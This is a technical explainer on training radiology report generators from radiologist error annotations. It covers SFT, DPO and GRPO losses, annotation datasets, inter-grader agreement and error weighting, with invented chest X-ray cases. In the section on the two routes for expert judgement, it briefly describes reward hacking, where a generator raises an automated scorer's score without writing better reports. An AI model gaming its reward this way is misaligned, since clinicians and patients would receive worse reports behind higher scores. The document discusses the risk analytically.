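# Turning radiologist error annotations into training signal for report generation

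## Report generation, its training and where expert grading enters

Radiology report generation is the task of writing, from a medical image, the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. The generator is a vision-language model, which joins a language model to an image encoder so that each word depends on the image as well as on the words before it. It takes in one or more images from a study and often the indication, a line on why a clinician ordered the scan. It writes the findings, which describe what is visible, and in some systems also the impression, the short diagnostic conclusion that most referring doctors read first. *e-Health CSIRO at RRG24* (Nicolson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry to a shared task that asked for both sections. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) rewards agreement between the two, because a conclusion in the impression needs support in the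 findings.

Most published work is on chest X-rays, largely because the big public datasets that pair images with reports are of chest X-rays. The largest, MIMIC-CXR, holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies.

Here is an invented case. The indication reads "shortness of breath after central line placement".

| Reference report (findings) | Candidate report (findings) |
|---|---|
| A right jugular catheter ends in the superior vena cava. There is a small right apical pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. | A right jugular line terminates in the superior vena cava. There is a small left pleural effusion. The heart is normal in size. |

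The reference report is the one a radiologist wrote for the study in routine care, and the candidate report is the one being evaluated. "Line terminates" for "catheter ends" is a harmless rewording, and so is the sentence about the heart. The left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) is a false finding. The pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall) is an omission, and was probably the one thing the clinician needed to know about a breathless patient with a new central line. Radiologists call an error clinically significant when they judge that it could change the patient's care.

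Real generators make the same kinds of mistake. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a board-certified radiologist colour-code reports from CheXagent-2, a strong chest X-ray model. One report mentioned an opacity at the left base, wrongly described the rest of the lungs as clear, and omitted small effusions on both sides.

### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

Developers normally train a generator by supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to reproduce reference reports word by word. Write $x$ for the image and indication, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the words of the reference report, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the generator assigns. The loss is

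$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

It is small when the generator puts high probability on each word that the radiologist actually wrote, given the words before it. (Strictly the units are tokens, which may be fragments of words.)

Suppose the reference says "catheter", but the generator gives "catheter" a probability of 0.1 and "line" 0.8. The loss for that word is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. The next reference sentence is "There is a small right apical pneumothorax", and after "There is" the generator gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and "no" 0.8. The loss is again 2.3, even though "line" is a synonym for "catheter" while "no" is the start of "no pneumothorax". The loss at "pneumothorax" doesn't correct for this, because the generator predicts that word after seeing "small right apical" in the reference, which makes it easy to predict.

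The loss can instead weight some tokens more than others. *LLM-RG4* (2024) gives every token a coefficient, equal to 1 by default and higher for tokens that matter to a diagnostic label. Weers, Rueckert and Menten (2026), in *Weighting What Matters*, tried a simpler version on retinal scans, with a list of 56 keywords such as "no", "multiple" and "drusen" (deposits under the retina). On staging macular degeneration, the weighted model trained on a tenth of the data reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.490, against 0.481 for the unweighted model trained on all of it. The test set had only 86 reports, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the direction of the result supports the case against equal weights. A keyword list is still imprecise, because it raises the weight of every "no", including those that no clinician would miss.

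Normal findings and stock phrases fill most reports. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT therefore teaches a model to repeat common sentences and overlook rare findings such as a tumour or a fracture. SFT also gives the model no examples of what not to write. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which training general language models on good answers also raised the probability of the bad ones.

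Training on whole-report feedback after SFT can improve on SFT alone. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray generator with SFT and then reinforcement learning. The second stage raised its micro-averaged F1 on diagnostic labels from 49.0 to 57.0 and its score on GREEN, an error metric not used in the reward, from 29.1 to 32.7. A general-purpose model that skipped the radiology SFT reached only 47.4 on the label score after the same reinforcement learning, so feedback complements SFT and does not replace it. *Astra* (2026) reports a similar gain over SFT on 3D CT scans.

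### The automatic metrics

Training on feedback needs a reward, a number for a whole generated report that training tries to raise. The usual choices compare the candidate with the reference. According to *RaTEScore* (2024), BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of *n* words) that also occur in the reference. ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. BERTScore compares words through contextual embeddings, vectors from a pretrained language model, so "line" can count as close to "catheter". Two other metrics compare the clinical content extracted from each report. CheXbert, a classifier that Smit, Jain and colleagues introduced in *CheXbert* (2020), labels each report for 14 observations, including pneumothorax and pleural effusion, and the score compares the two sets of labels. *RadGraph* (2021) supplies a model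 that extracts anatomical terms, observations (present, uncertain or absent) and the relations between them, such as "located at". RadGraph F1 measures how far the two extractions overlap. On the invented pair, CheXbert should register both the missed pneumothorax and the false effusion, but it would count them as one error each, and its 14 labels don't record the side or size of a finding. None of these five metrics includes a radiologist's judgement of how much an error matters, which expert grading would add.

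### From a preference to a reward

The standard method of learning from human feedback starts by having the SFT model write two reports for the same image and a radiologist pick the better one. The chosen report $y_c$ and the rejected report $y_r$ form a preference pair. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure with radiologists as the labellers, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the mathematics.

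A choice between two reports is not yet a number for either. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every report has a hidden quality $r^*(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one report to another depends on the gap:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With a gap of zero the radiologist is as likely to pick either report. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Notice that adding the same constant to both qualities changes nothing. A preference therefore carries no information about whether the better report was any good: both may have missed the pneumothorax.

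The next step is to estimate the hidden quality with a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

which pushes the score of the chosen report above that of the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. After this the reward model can score reports that no radiologist has seen.

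Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to write reports that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own reports. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The subscript refers to the frozen model, not the reference report.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto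 a single high-scoring answer. For example, a radiology policy might write the same normal report for every patient.

### Direct preference optimization

The full procedure is laborious, since it involves a reward model and repeated sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

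In words, take the starting model, multiply the probability of each report by an amount that grows with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible report, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

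Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same image, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each ratio measures how much more likely a report is under the policy than under the starting model. The loss falls when the ratio for the chosen report grows relative to the ratio for the rejected one. When training starts, both ratios equal 1 and the loss for every pair is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen report and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect for pairs the policy still ranks wrongly.

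Unlike SFT, DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected report. When two reports open with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly, so the push begins at the first word that differs. If that word is the "a" or "no" before "pneumothorax", DPO acts directly on an error that SFT penalizes like a swapped synonym. But if the reports differ in twenty places, the loss can't isolate the difference that decided the radiologist's choice.

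### Group relative policy optimization

DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed stock of pairs, which the starting model wrote and the policy gradually leaves behind. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, has the policy write new reports throughout training. The older method for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network of about the generator's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with it. For each image the policy samples a group of $N$ reports, a grader gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, and each report receives the advantage

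$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

Four reports with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last report more likely and the first less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the image teaches nothing. For every token of report $i$, the policy then maximises

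$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the report. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band in one round, and the KL term is the same restraint as before.

The formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If the four rewards had been 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, the advantages would have been the same. An error's severity therefore counts only relative to the other reports on the same image. If those reports would otherwise receive equal rewards, random noise in the grading can affect the advantages as much as a missed pneumothorax would in another group.

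The other problem is that every token in a report shares one advantage. Lu and colleagues object that this gives "There is" as much credit as "effusion". Their reward is CheXbert F1, with a little BLEU added late in training, and they multiply the advantage by a weight for each token. The weights come from either word statistics or the token's influence on CheXbert's labels. A radiologist who marks the faulty phrase shows directly which tokens matter.

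### Two routes for expert judgement

None of these formulas specifies where the preference or reward comes from. The direct route uses the expert's judgement as the training data. A radiologist chooses the better of two candidate reports or corrects a faulty one, and the result is used as a preference pair in DPO or to fit a reward model.

This requires a great deal of reading. Gundersen and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps with 512 prompts per step and 8 reports per prompt, which comes to about 1.2 million reports to grade. At one minute each, a radiologist would need some 20,000 hours, and training would have to pause for the grading. DPO is easier to accommodate because the labelling can be done before training. Even so, Hein and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 80,000 training examples for their first model, and called the cost of radiologist preferences at that scale prohibitive.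 Vahdati and colleagues also say the field has been slow to adopt the method because it needs radiologists' feedback.

The indirect route uses the radiologist's time to build an error scorer, an automated model or formula that estimates the errors a radiologist would find in a candidate report. The scorer then either selects the chosen and rejected reports for DPO or supplies the rewards for GRPO. Hein and colleagues used GREEN as one of their graders for DPO. Gundersen and colleagues used RadCliQ to supply the rewards for GRPO. RadCliQ combines BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, and it agrees with experts better than any of the three alone.

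The direct and indirect routes overlap somewhat, because a reward model fitted to radiologists' preferences is also a stand-in for them. In practice, that model learns from comparisons of one generator's reports, while developers reuse an error scorer on generators that its annotators never saw. The direct route is limited sooner by radiologists' time. The indirect route can grade millions of reports, but the generator also learns from the scorer's mistakes and may find ways to raise the score without writing a better report, which is known as reward hacking.

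## What radiologists record when they grade a report

A report generator can learn only from what radiologists wrote down. In the published datasets, radiologists count the errors in a candidate report by category, grade how serious each error is, correct the report line by line, rate it as a whole, or pick the better of two reports. Each of these five kinds of record leaves out something that a model trained on it would need, whether that model is a generator, a reward model or an error scorer.

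### Error counts by category

The best-known counts are in ReXVal, a 2023 dataset of chest X-ray reports. It pairs each of 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR with four candidate reports, and six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in all 200 pairs. They used six error categories, listed in *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024), and counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately within each.

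In a version of the invented case with more findings, the reference report reads: "A right jugular catheter ends in the superior vena cava. There is a small right apical pneumothorax. A moderate left pleural effusion has increased since yesterday. There is a nodule in the right upper lobe." The candidate reads: "A right jugular catheter ends in the superior vena cava. There is mild pulmonary oedema. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is a nodule in the right lower lobe. Heart size is unchanged."

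| ReXVal category | Error in the candidate report | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | Significant |
| Missing finding | Right apical pneumothorax | Significant |
| Wrong location | Nodule in the lower lobe, not the upper | Insignificant |
| Wrong severity of a finding | Effusion small, not moderate | Significant |
| Comparison absent from the reference | Heart size "unchanged" | Insignificant |
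| Missing comparison with an earlier study | Growth of the effusion | Significant |

The nodule is debatable. A follow-up CT would find it in either lobe, but another radiologist might well call the error significant.

ReXVal would record this report as twelve counts, one for each combination of error category and significance level. A model trained on those counts could learn how many errors the radiologist found, what kinds they were, and how many could change the patient's care. It would have to guess which sentence was wrong by comparing the two reports. It also couldn't learn that the missed pneumothorax matters more than the understated effusion, because each counts as one significant error.

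The totals also depend on counting conventions. The effusion sentence counts as two errors here, one for size and one for omitting the growth. If the candidate had put the pneumothorax on the left, a grader could record either one wrong location or a false finding plus a missing one. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) needed an explicit rule for its automated error counter, which treats a left-right swap as one error about one finding. *RadReason* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes false findings and omissions as the most frequent errors, but also as ambiguous.

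ReXVal is also limited as training material because its candidates are other patients' reports from the MIMIC-CXR training set, not the output of a report generator. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) states that each candidate was chosen to score well on a particular automatic metric (BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert or RadGraph). ReXVal's errors therefore come from pairing a radiologist's report with the wrong patient, and the dataset contains few of the garbled or repetitive sentences that a generator can produce.

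RadEvalExpert is closer to the real task. It has 624 candidates, which three generators produced for 208 chest X-ray references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions). Radiologists marked each error as significant or insignificant, using a scheme that includes a category for inarticulate text. They found an average of 3.94 significant errors per candidate.

### Severity grades

A severity grade replaces the split between significant and insignificant with a longer scale. (It measures how bad the mistake is. ReXVal's "wrong severity" category concerns how bad the disease is.) Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *FineRadScore*, had radiologists use four levels of error:

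- Emergent errors suggest a need for immediate intervention. An example is a missed tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the heart and lungs.
- Urgent errors may harm the patient if nobody acts on them soon, as with a missed pneumonia.
- Actionable nonurgent errors can wait but may still affect health, as with a nodule that requires follow-up.
- Errors that are not actionable would make no difference to management. An old-looking rib fracture is one example.

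A separate label, "invalid comparison", covered references to an earlier scan that the generator had never seen.

A learner can infer from these grades that the missed pneumothorax is worse than the misplaced nodule, but not how much worse. The grades don't show whether an emergent error equals two errors of the lowest grade or fifty, so any numerical weights are the developer's choice.

The grade also depends on facts outside the report. Baharoon and colleagues give the example of aortic calcification, which is expected at age 75 but may need action at 25. Huang and colleagues instructed graders to consider that the patients were in intensive care. If a model is trained on only the two reports, without age, indication or setting, its training data will contain similar errors with different grades and nothing to explain the difference. Grades given for intensive care patients may also be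 unsuitable for outpatients.

### Line-by-line corrections

Huang and colleagues collected both severity grades and corrections in a dataset named ReFiSco-v1. They sampled 100 chest X-ray studies from the MIMIC-CXR test set. A generator called ClsGen wrote the findings, and GPT-4 summarised these into an impression. Two radiologists, one board-certified with seven years' experience and the other a resident, divided the studies between them. While viewing the images, they deleted, rewrote or inserted as few lines as possible to correct each report, and graded the severity of the error in each line.

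In one worked example, a generated report described three left lung nodules, suspicious for metastases. The radiologist changed "three" to "two" and graded the error actionable nonurgent because the number might affect follow-up. The radiologist also added a missing opacity at the left lung base and graded the omission urgent, since the patient had a fever with a low white cell count and the opacity could be pneumonia. The radiologist deleted another line, "Multiple lung nodules", because it was repetitive.

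Corrections contain more information than any of the other records. They give the location of the error, the correct text and, in this dataset, a grade for the mistake. Because the radiologists changed as little as possible, the original and corrected reports differ in few places, so a DPO pair made from them isolates the errors fairly well.

The annotations still have gaps. In the invented case, the effusion line would get one rewrite and one grade, although it contains two errors under ReXVal's scheme. Not every edit corrects a factual mistake, as the deletion of the repeated line shows, so a learner that treats all edits as factual errors will mislabel some. Corrections of one report don't show how it compares with another report that needed different corrections. The 100 studies come from only 14 patients, so the findings are probably less varied than they would be in 100 studies of different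 patients.

### Overall ratings

RadPref, which Baharoon and colleagues released with their CRIMSON scorer, contains 100 chest X-ray cases, each with a reference report and two candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5 against the reference. A 1 means the candidate is completely wrong or clinically dangerous, a 3 means it is partially correct with some significant errors, and a 5 means it is clinically equivalent to the reference. The radiologists also recorded each false finding, missing finding and error in describing a finding, along with its clinical significance.

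Unlike a preference between two reports, ratings of 1 and 2 show that both are poor as well as which is better. But they don't identify the errors responsible. A report might get a 2 for a missed pneumothorax or for several smaller mistakes. The steps of the scale may also be unequal, and one radiologist's 3 may be another's 2.

For RadPref, radiologists scored the two candidate reports separately, and Baharoon and colleagues took the difference between the scores as the preference. Two candidates that both score 3 are therefore tied, even if the radiologist would have picked one if asked to choose between them.

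A more serious problem for training on RadPref is that every pair in the released data compares a report by MedGemma (a medical vision-language model) with one written by GPT, as Corbière and colleagues found. Baharoon and colleagues describe candidates from several sources: MedGemma reports, randomly sampled reports, reports matched by similarity, and reports edited by a language model. If the radiologists tended to rate one source higher, a reward model could predict many of their preferences by recognising that source's phrasing. It might then reward the same phrasing in new reports, whether or not the findings were right. Nobody has shown that a model does this on RadPref, but accuracy on held-out RadPref pairs couldn't rule it out, because those pairs have the same two sources. Pairs from a single generator would be a better test.

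### Pairwise preferences

Ostmeier and colleagues collected 100 pairs of that kind to validate their GREEN scorer. Half the cases came from ReXVal and half from the rest of the MIMIC-CXR test set, and one image-captioning model generated both candidate reports. Two board-certified radiologists, one with over 5 years' experience and the other with over 25, saw the X-ray and the two reports, chose one report, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

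The choice shows which of the two reports the radiologist preferred, and the confidence score roughly indicates how clear that preference was. A 9 probably means a larger gap in quality than a 2, although the two radiologists may have used the scale differently. Neither the choice nor the score gives the reason for the preference. If one report mentions the pneumothorax and the other describes the catheter better, the learner has to infer from many pairs that radiologists care more about the pneumothorax, and 100 pairs is very few for that.

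When the two radiologists chose differently, Ostmeier and colleagues treated the reports as equally good and excluded the case. They do not state how many cases they excluded, but GREEN's results allow a rough estimate. GREEN agreed with 62% of the remaining preferences, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 75%, and an interval that wide fits a sample of roughly 50 to 60 pairs. If that is how many remained, the radiologists disagreed on nearly half of the cases, about as often as if both had chosen at random. However, the interval would look the same if more pairs remained and they tested GREEN on only a subset.

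Other protocols handle reports of similar quality differently. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (2026), a review, describes a study by Tanno and colleagues with 500 cases, in which radiologists could call two reports equivalent. It also describes a study by Tu and colleagues with 246 cases, in which radiologists ranked four reports per case, three from versions of one model and one original. Ranking four reports gives six pairwise preferences per case, more than comparing two reports does, but three of the six involve the original and could again teach a learner to recognise a report's source.

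### Against the reference or against the image

The radiologists who graded ReXVal, RadEvalExpert and RadPref compared each candidate with a reference report, while those who corrected ReFiSco-v1 or chose between Ostmeier and colleagues' pairs looked at the image. The two methods can lead radiologists to penalise different sentences. They still overlap, because a radiologist wrote the reference from the image, and Huang and colleagues later used the corrected reports as references for testing a scorer.

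If the candidate mentions an old rib fracture that is visible on the X-ray but missing from the reference, grading against the reference marks a correct finding as false. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unsupported claims they counted may be true findings that the radiologist omitted. References can also be wrong. In Tanno and colleagues' study, as the review reports it, the original reports averaged 0.10 clinically significant errors each, compared with 0.29 for the AI reports. A generator trained on reference-based grades would learn to leave out what its references leave out and would sometimes lose reward for correct findings.

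In the invented example, the candidate loses a point for not mentioning that the effusion has grown. Neither a generator nor a radiologist could determine that from today's image alone, so if the generator received only that image, the penalty can only train it to guess. For a generator without access to earlier images, ReXVal's sixth category, which penalises omitted comparisons, is therefore a doubtful source of reward, but the fifth, which penalises invented comparisons, is still useful.

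When radiologists grade from the image, the label depends on how they read the X-ray as well as how they judge the text, so two graders have more to disagree about. No dataset here has the same candidates graded both ways, so these datasets can't show how often the method changes the label.

### How far the graders agree

The datasets above all cover chest X-rays. Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT from 50 chest and 50 abdominal CT studies. A language model rewrote each reference report into three candidates, inserting zero to seven errors in each. Two of four board-certified radiologists read each of the 300 candidates against its reference, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. They logged every error and ranked the three candidates for each study.

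The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$. Take every possible pair of candidates, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that two graders put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At 0.81 the graders agree on about 90% of pairs, and at 0.40 on 70%. (Error counts often tie, and a version called $\tau_b$ adjusts for that, so these percentages are approximate.)

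| Dataset | Candidates | Graders per candidate | Graded against | Agreement, all errors | Agreement, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 | 6 | Reference | 0.81 | – |
| RadPref | 200 | 3 | Reference | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 | 2 | Reference | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| ReFiSco-v1 | 100 studies | 1 | Image | – | – |

Corbière and colleagues list no agreement figure for RadEvalExpert, and ReFiSco-v1 can't have one because no report had two graders.

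In both datasets that report the two figures, radiologists agree more on how many errors a report has than on how many are significant. The gap is wide on CT. The language model had inserted every error as a significant one, but of the errors they logged, the radiologists rated only 29% as significant. This is a problem for training because expert grading was supposed to add judgments of significance to the automatic metrics. However, the CT candidates are artificial, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.40 may come from the candidates as much as from the type of scan.

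Agreement also falls when radiologists record errors in more detail. Ostmeier and colleagues report correlations of 0.41 to 0.60 for ReXVal's counts by category, compared with 0.81 for total counts. Agreement is even weaker for rare categories. On MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement on comparison errors was 0.42, with a confidence interval that included zero, because the candidate reports differed on these errors in only eight studies. A reward with a separate term for each category would therefore use the least reliable part of the annotation.

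Some of the disagreement comes from individual graders' habits. Two ReXVal radiologists reading the same report differed by 0.83 significant errors on average. This average ranged from about 0.5 for the most similar pair of graders to 1.4 for the least similar. On false findings, one of the six radiologists was about twice as far from the group average as the next furthest. If one radiologist finds two significant errors in a report and another finds three in a different report on the same image, that is weak evidence that the first report is better, because two graders differ by about one error even on a single report.

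When one radiologist grades both reports in a pair, any consistent strictness largely cancels out of the difference between the grades. This suits DPO and GRPO, which compare reports on the same image. Developers should therefore build each pair or group from one radiologist's grades, or from the average grades of several radiologists who all read the same reports. ReXVal has grades from six radiologists to average, but ReFiSco-v1 has only one radiologist's opinion of each report.

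Random disagreement between radiologists remains. A $\tau$ of 0.40 implies that a second radiologist would reverse three comparisons in ten, so many of the preference pairs built from those counts would train the generator to favor a report that another expert would rank lower. Discarding the disputed pairs, as Ostmeier and colleagues did, makes the labels less noisy but leaves mostly easy cases to train on.

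### Whether a count can stand in for a preference

Baharoon and colleagues argue that error counts may not capture what radiologists prefer, because experts give some types of error more weight than others. Suppose one report misses a tension pneumothorax and is otherwise perfect, while another misses two nodules that need follow-up. The first scores better because it has one significant error rather than two, but most radiologists would surely prefer the second. Severity grades would correct this case, but not cases where the preference depends on something other than errors, such as how many findings a report gets right.

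How often this happens in practice is less clear. In Ostmeier and colleagues' comparison, a plain error count predicted the radiologists' choices 57% of the time, and the GREEN score, which also credits correct findings, predicted them 62% of the time. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be chance. On RadPref, Corbière and colleagues' unweighted count matched the radiologists' rating differences as well as the severity-weighted CRIMSON score did, with a $\tau_b$ of 0.64 for each. The weighted score did better on a measure that also reflects the size of the differences (a correlation of 0.82 against 0.76), and the count tied the two candidates in 26 of the 100 cases. Both comparisons use automated scorers that differ in other ways, so neither isolates the effect of weighting.

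The strongest argument for preferences may be that radiologists agree on them more. On MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement on which candidate was most faithful to the reference was 0.65, against 0.40 for counts of significant errors. But the three candidates for a study usually had different numbers of planted errors, which must have made them easier to rank than two samples from one generator. Agreement on the total error count was also just as high, at 0.69. RadPref would allow a more direct test, since the same three radiologists rated its candidate reports and listed the errors in them. If a radiologist's error counts predict that radiologist's ratings, counts are an adequate substitute for preferences, at least for chest X-rays.

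## Converting graded errors into rewards and preference pairs

A developer must convert radiologists' error counts, grades and corrections into rewards, preference pairs or labels before using them to train a generator. The choice of conversion can change which of two reports the generator learns to prefer. Here are two candidate reports for the breathless patient with a new central line, whose reference report describes a small right apical pneumothorax, no effusion and a normal heart.

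| Report A | Report B |
|---|---|
| A right jugular catheter ends in the superior vena cava. There is no pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. | A right jugular catheter ends in the superior vena cava. There is a small right apical pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion. Heart size is normal and unchanged. There is an old left rib fracture. The aorta is mildly calcified. |

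Report A makes one significant error by denying the pneumothorax. Report B reports the pneumothorax correctly but has three insignificant errors: an invented comparison ("unchanged"), a false rib fracture and a false calcification.

### A weighted error count

The simplest reward is a negative count with a weight for each grade of error:

$$r = -(w_{\text{sig}}\, n_{\text{sig}} + w_{\text{ins}}\, n_{\text{ins}}).$$

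Report A earns $-w_{\text{sig}}$ and report B earns $-3w_{\text{ins}}$, so B wins only if a significant error weighs more than three insignificant ones. With $w_{\text{ins}} = 1$:

| $w_{\text{sig}}$ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Preferred report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | A |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | Tie |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | B |

Adding up all the errors, as in the first row, would train the generator to prefer the report that denies the pneumothorax. If $w_{\text{sig}}$ exceeds the largest number of insignificant errors in any report, the report with fewer significant errors always ranks higher, and insignificant errors only break ties.

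*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) goes further and gives insignificant errors no weight. It converts radiologists' error counts into a score of $\max(0,\, 1 - 0.15\, n_{\text{sig}})$, which it uses in worked examples for an automated judge, not to train a generator. Report A would score 0.85 and report B would score 1. As a reward, this formula would not penalize the generator for inventing old rib fractures. It would also give every report with seven or more significant errors the same score of zero.

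### Ranking reports into pairs

The procedure for making a DPO pair is:

1. Sample several reports for one image and have the same radiologist grade them all.
2. Compute the reward of each.
3. Take the highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected.
4. Discard the image if all the rewards are equal.

Hein and colleagues used this rule with four reports per image, but graded the reports with an automated metric. With GREEN, all four reports tied on only 1.6% of images for their first model and 2.5% for their second. Whole-number error counts should tie more often, since they take few distinct values. If several reports share the top reward, the developer can pick one at random or separate them using another part of the annotation, such as an overall rating.

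A preference between nearly tied reports can also flip when one grade changes. With $w_{\text{sig}} = 5$, report B beats report A by 2. If a second radiologist called the rib fracture significant, B's reward would fall from −3 to −7 and A would win again. Requiring a minimum gap in reward discards some data but removes pairs that depend on a single doubtful grade. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) includes a similar rule, in words, in its prompt for an automated judge. The judge must declare a tie unless one report has a "meaningful clinical advantage", and must let a dominant missed emergency outweigh several minor differences.

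Suppose the developer keeps the pair, with B chosen and A rejected. Before training the DPO loss is 0.69, as for any pair. After some updates, the policy might be 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write B (a log-ratio of 2) and a twentieth as likely to write A (a log-ratio of −3). With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (2 - (-3))\big) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47.$$

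If the developer had used equal weights, A would be the chosen report. The same policy would then have a loss of $-\log \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.97$, and the next update would push it back towards reporting no pneumothorax.

The weights affect DPO only by determining which of the two reports is preferred. Raising $w_{\text{sig}}$ from 5 to 50 widens the gap between A and B from 2 to 47 but leaves the loss unchanged. DPO also raises the probability of the whole chosen report, including B's false rib fracture. If A had correctly said that the ribs were normal, the pair would train the generator to favor the false fracture over the correct finding.

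### Grading a group for GRPO

GRPO uses all the graded reports and not only the best and worst. Add a report C with one insignificant error and a report D with one significant and two insignificant errors:

| Report | Significant errors | Insignificant errors | Reward, weights 1 and 1 | Advantage | Reward, weights 5 and 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −5 | −0.45 |
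| B | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1.00 | −3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | −1 | 1.34 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1.00 | −7 | −1.34 |

With equal weights, training reinforces A as strongly as C, although A misses the pneumothorax. With weights of 5 and 1, A and B swap signs, and training reinforces C most strongly by a clear margin.

Within one image, then, the weights do their job. Between patients they can have no effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose that for one patient two of the four reports miss a pneumothorax and the other two are flawless, which gives rewards of −5, −5, 0 and 0. For another patient, two of the four invent an old rib fracture, which gives −1, −1, 0 and 0. The advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 in both groups, so the missed pneumothorax and the invented fracture produce equally strong updates. In general, if the reports in a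 group differ only in one kind of error, with weight $w$ and counts $n_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{-w n_i + w \bar n}{w\, \operatorname{std}(n)} = -\frac{n_i - \bar n}{\operatorname{std}(n)},$$

and the weight has cancelled.

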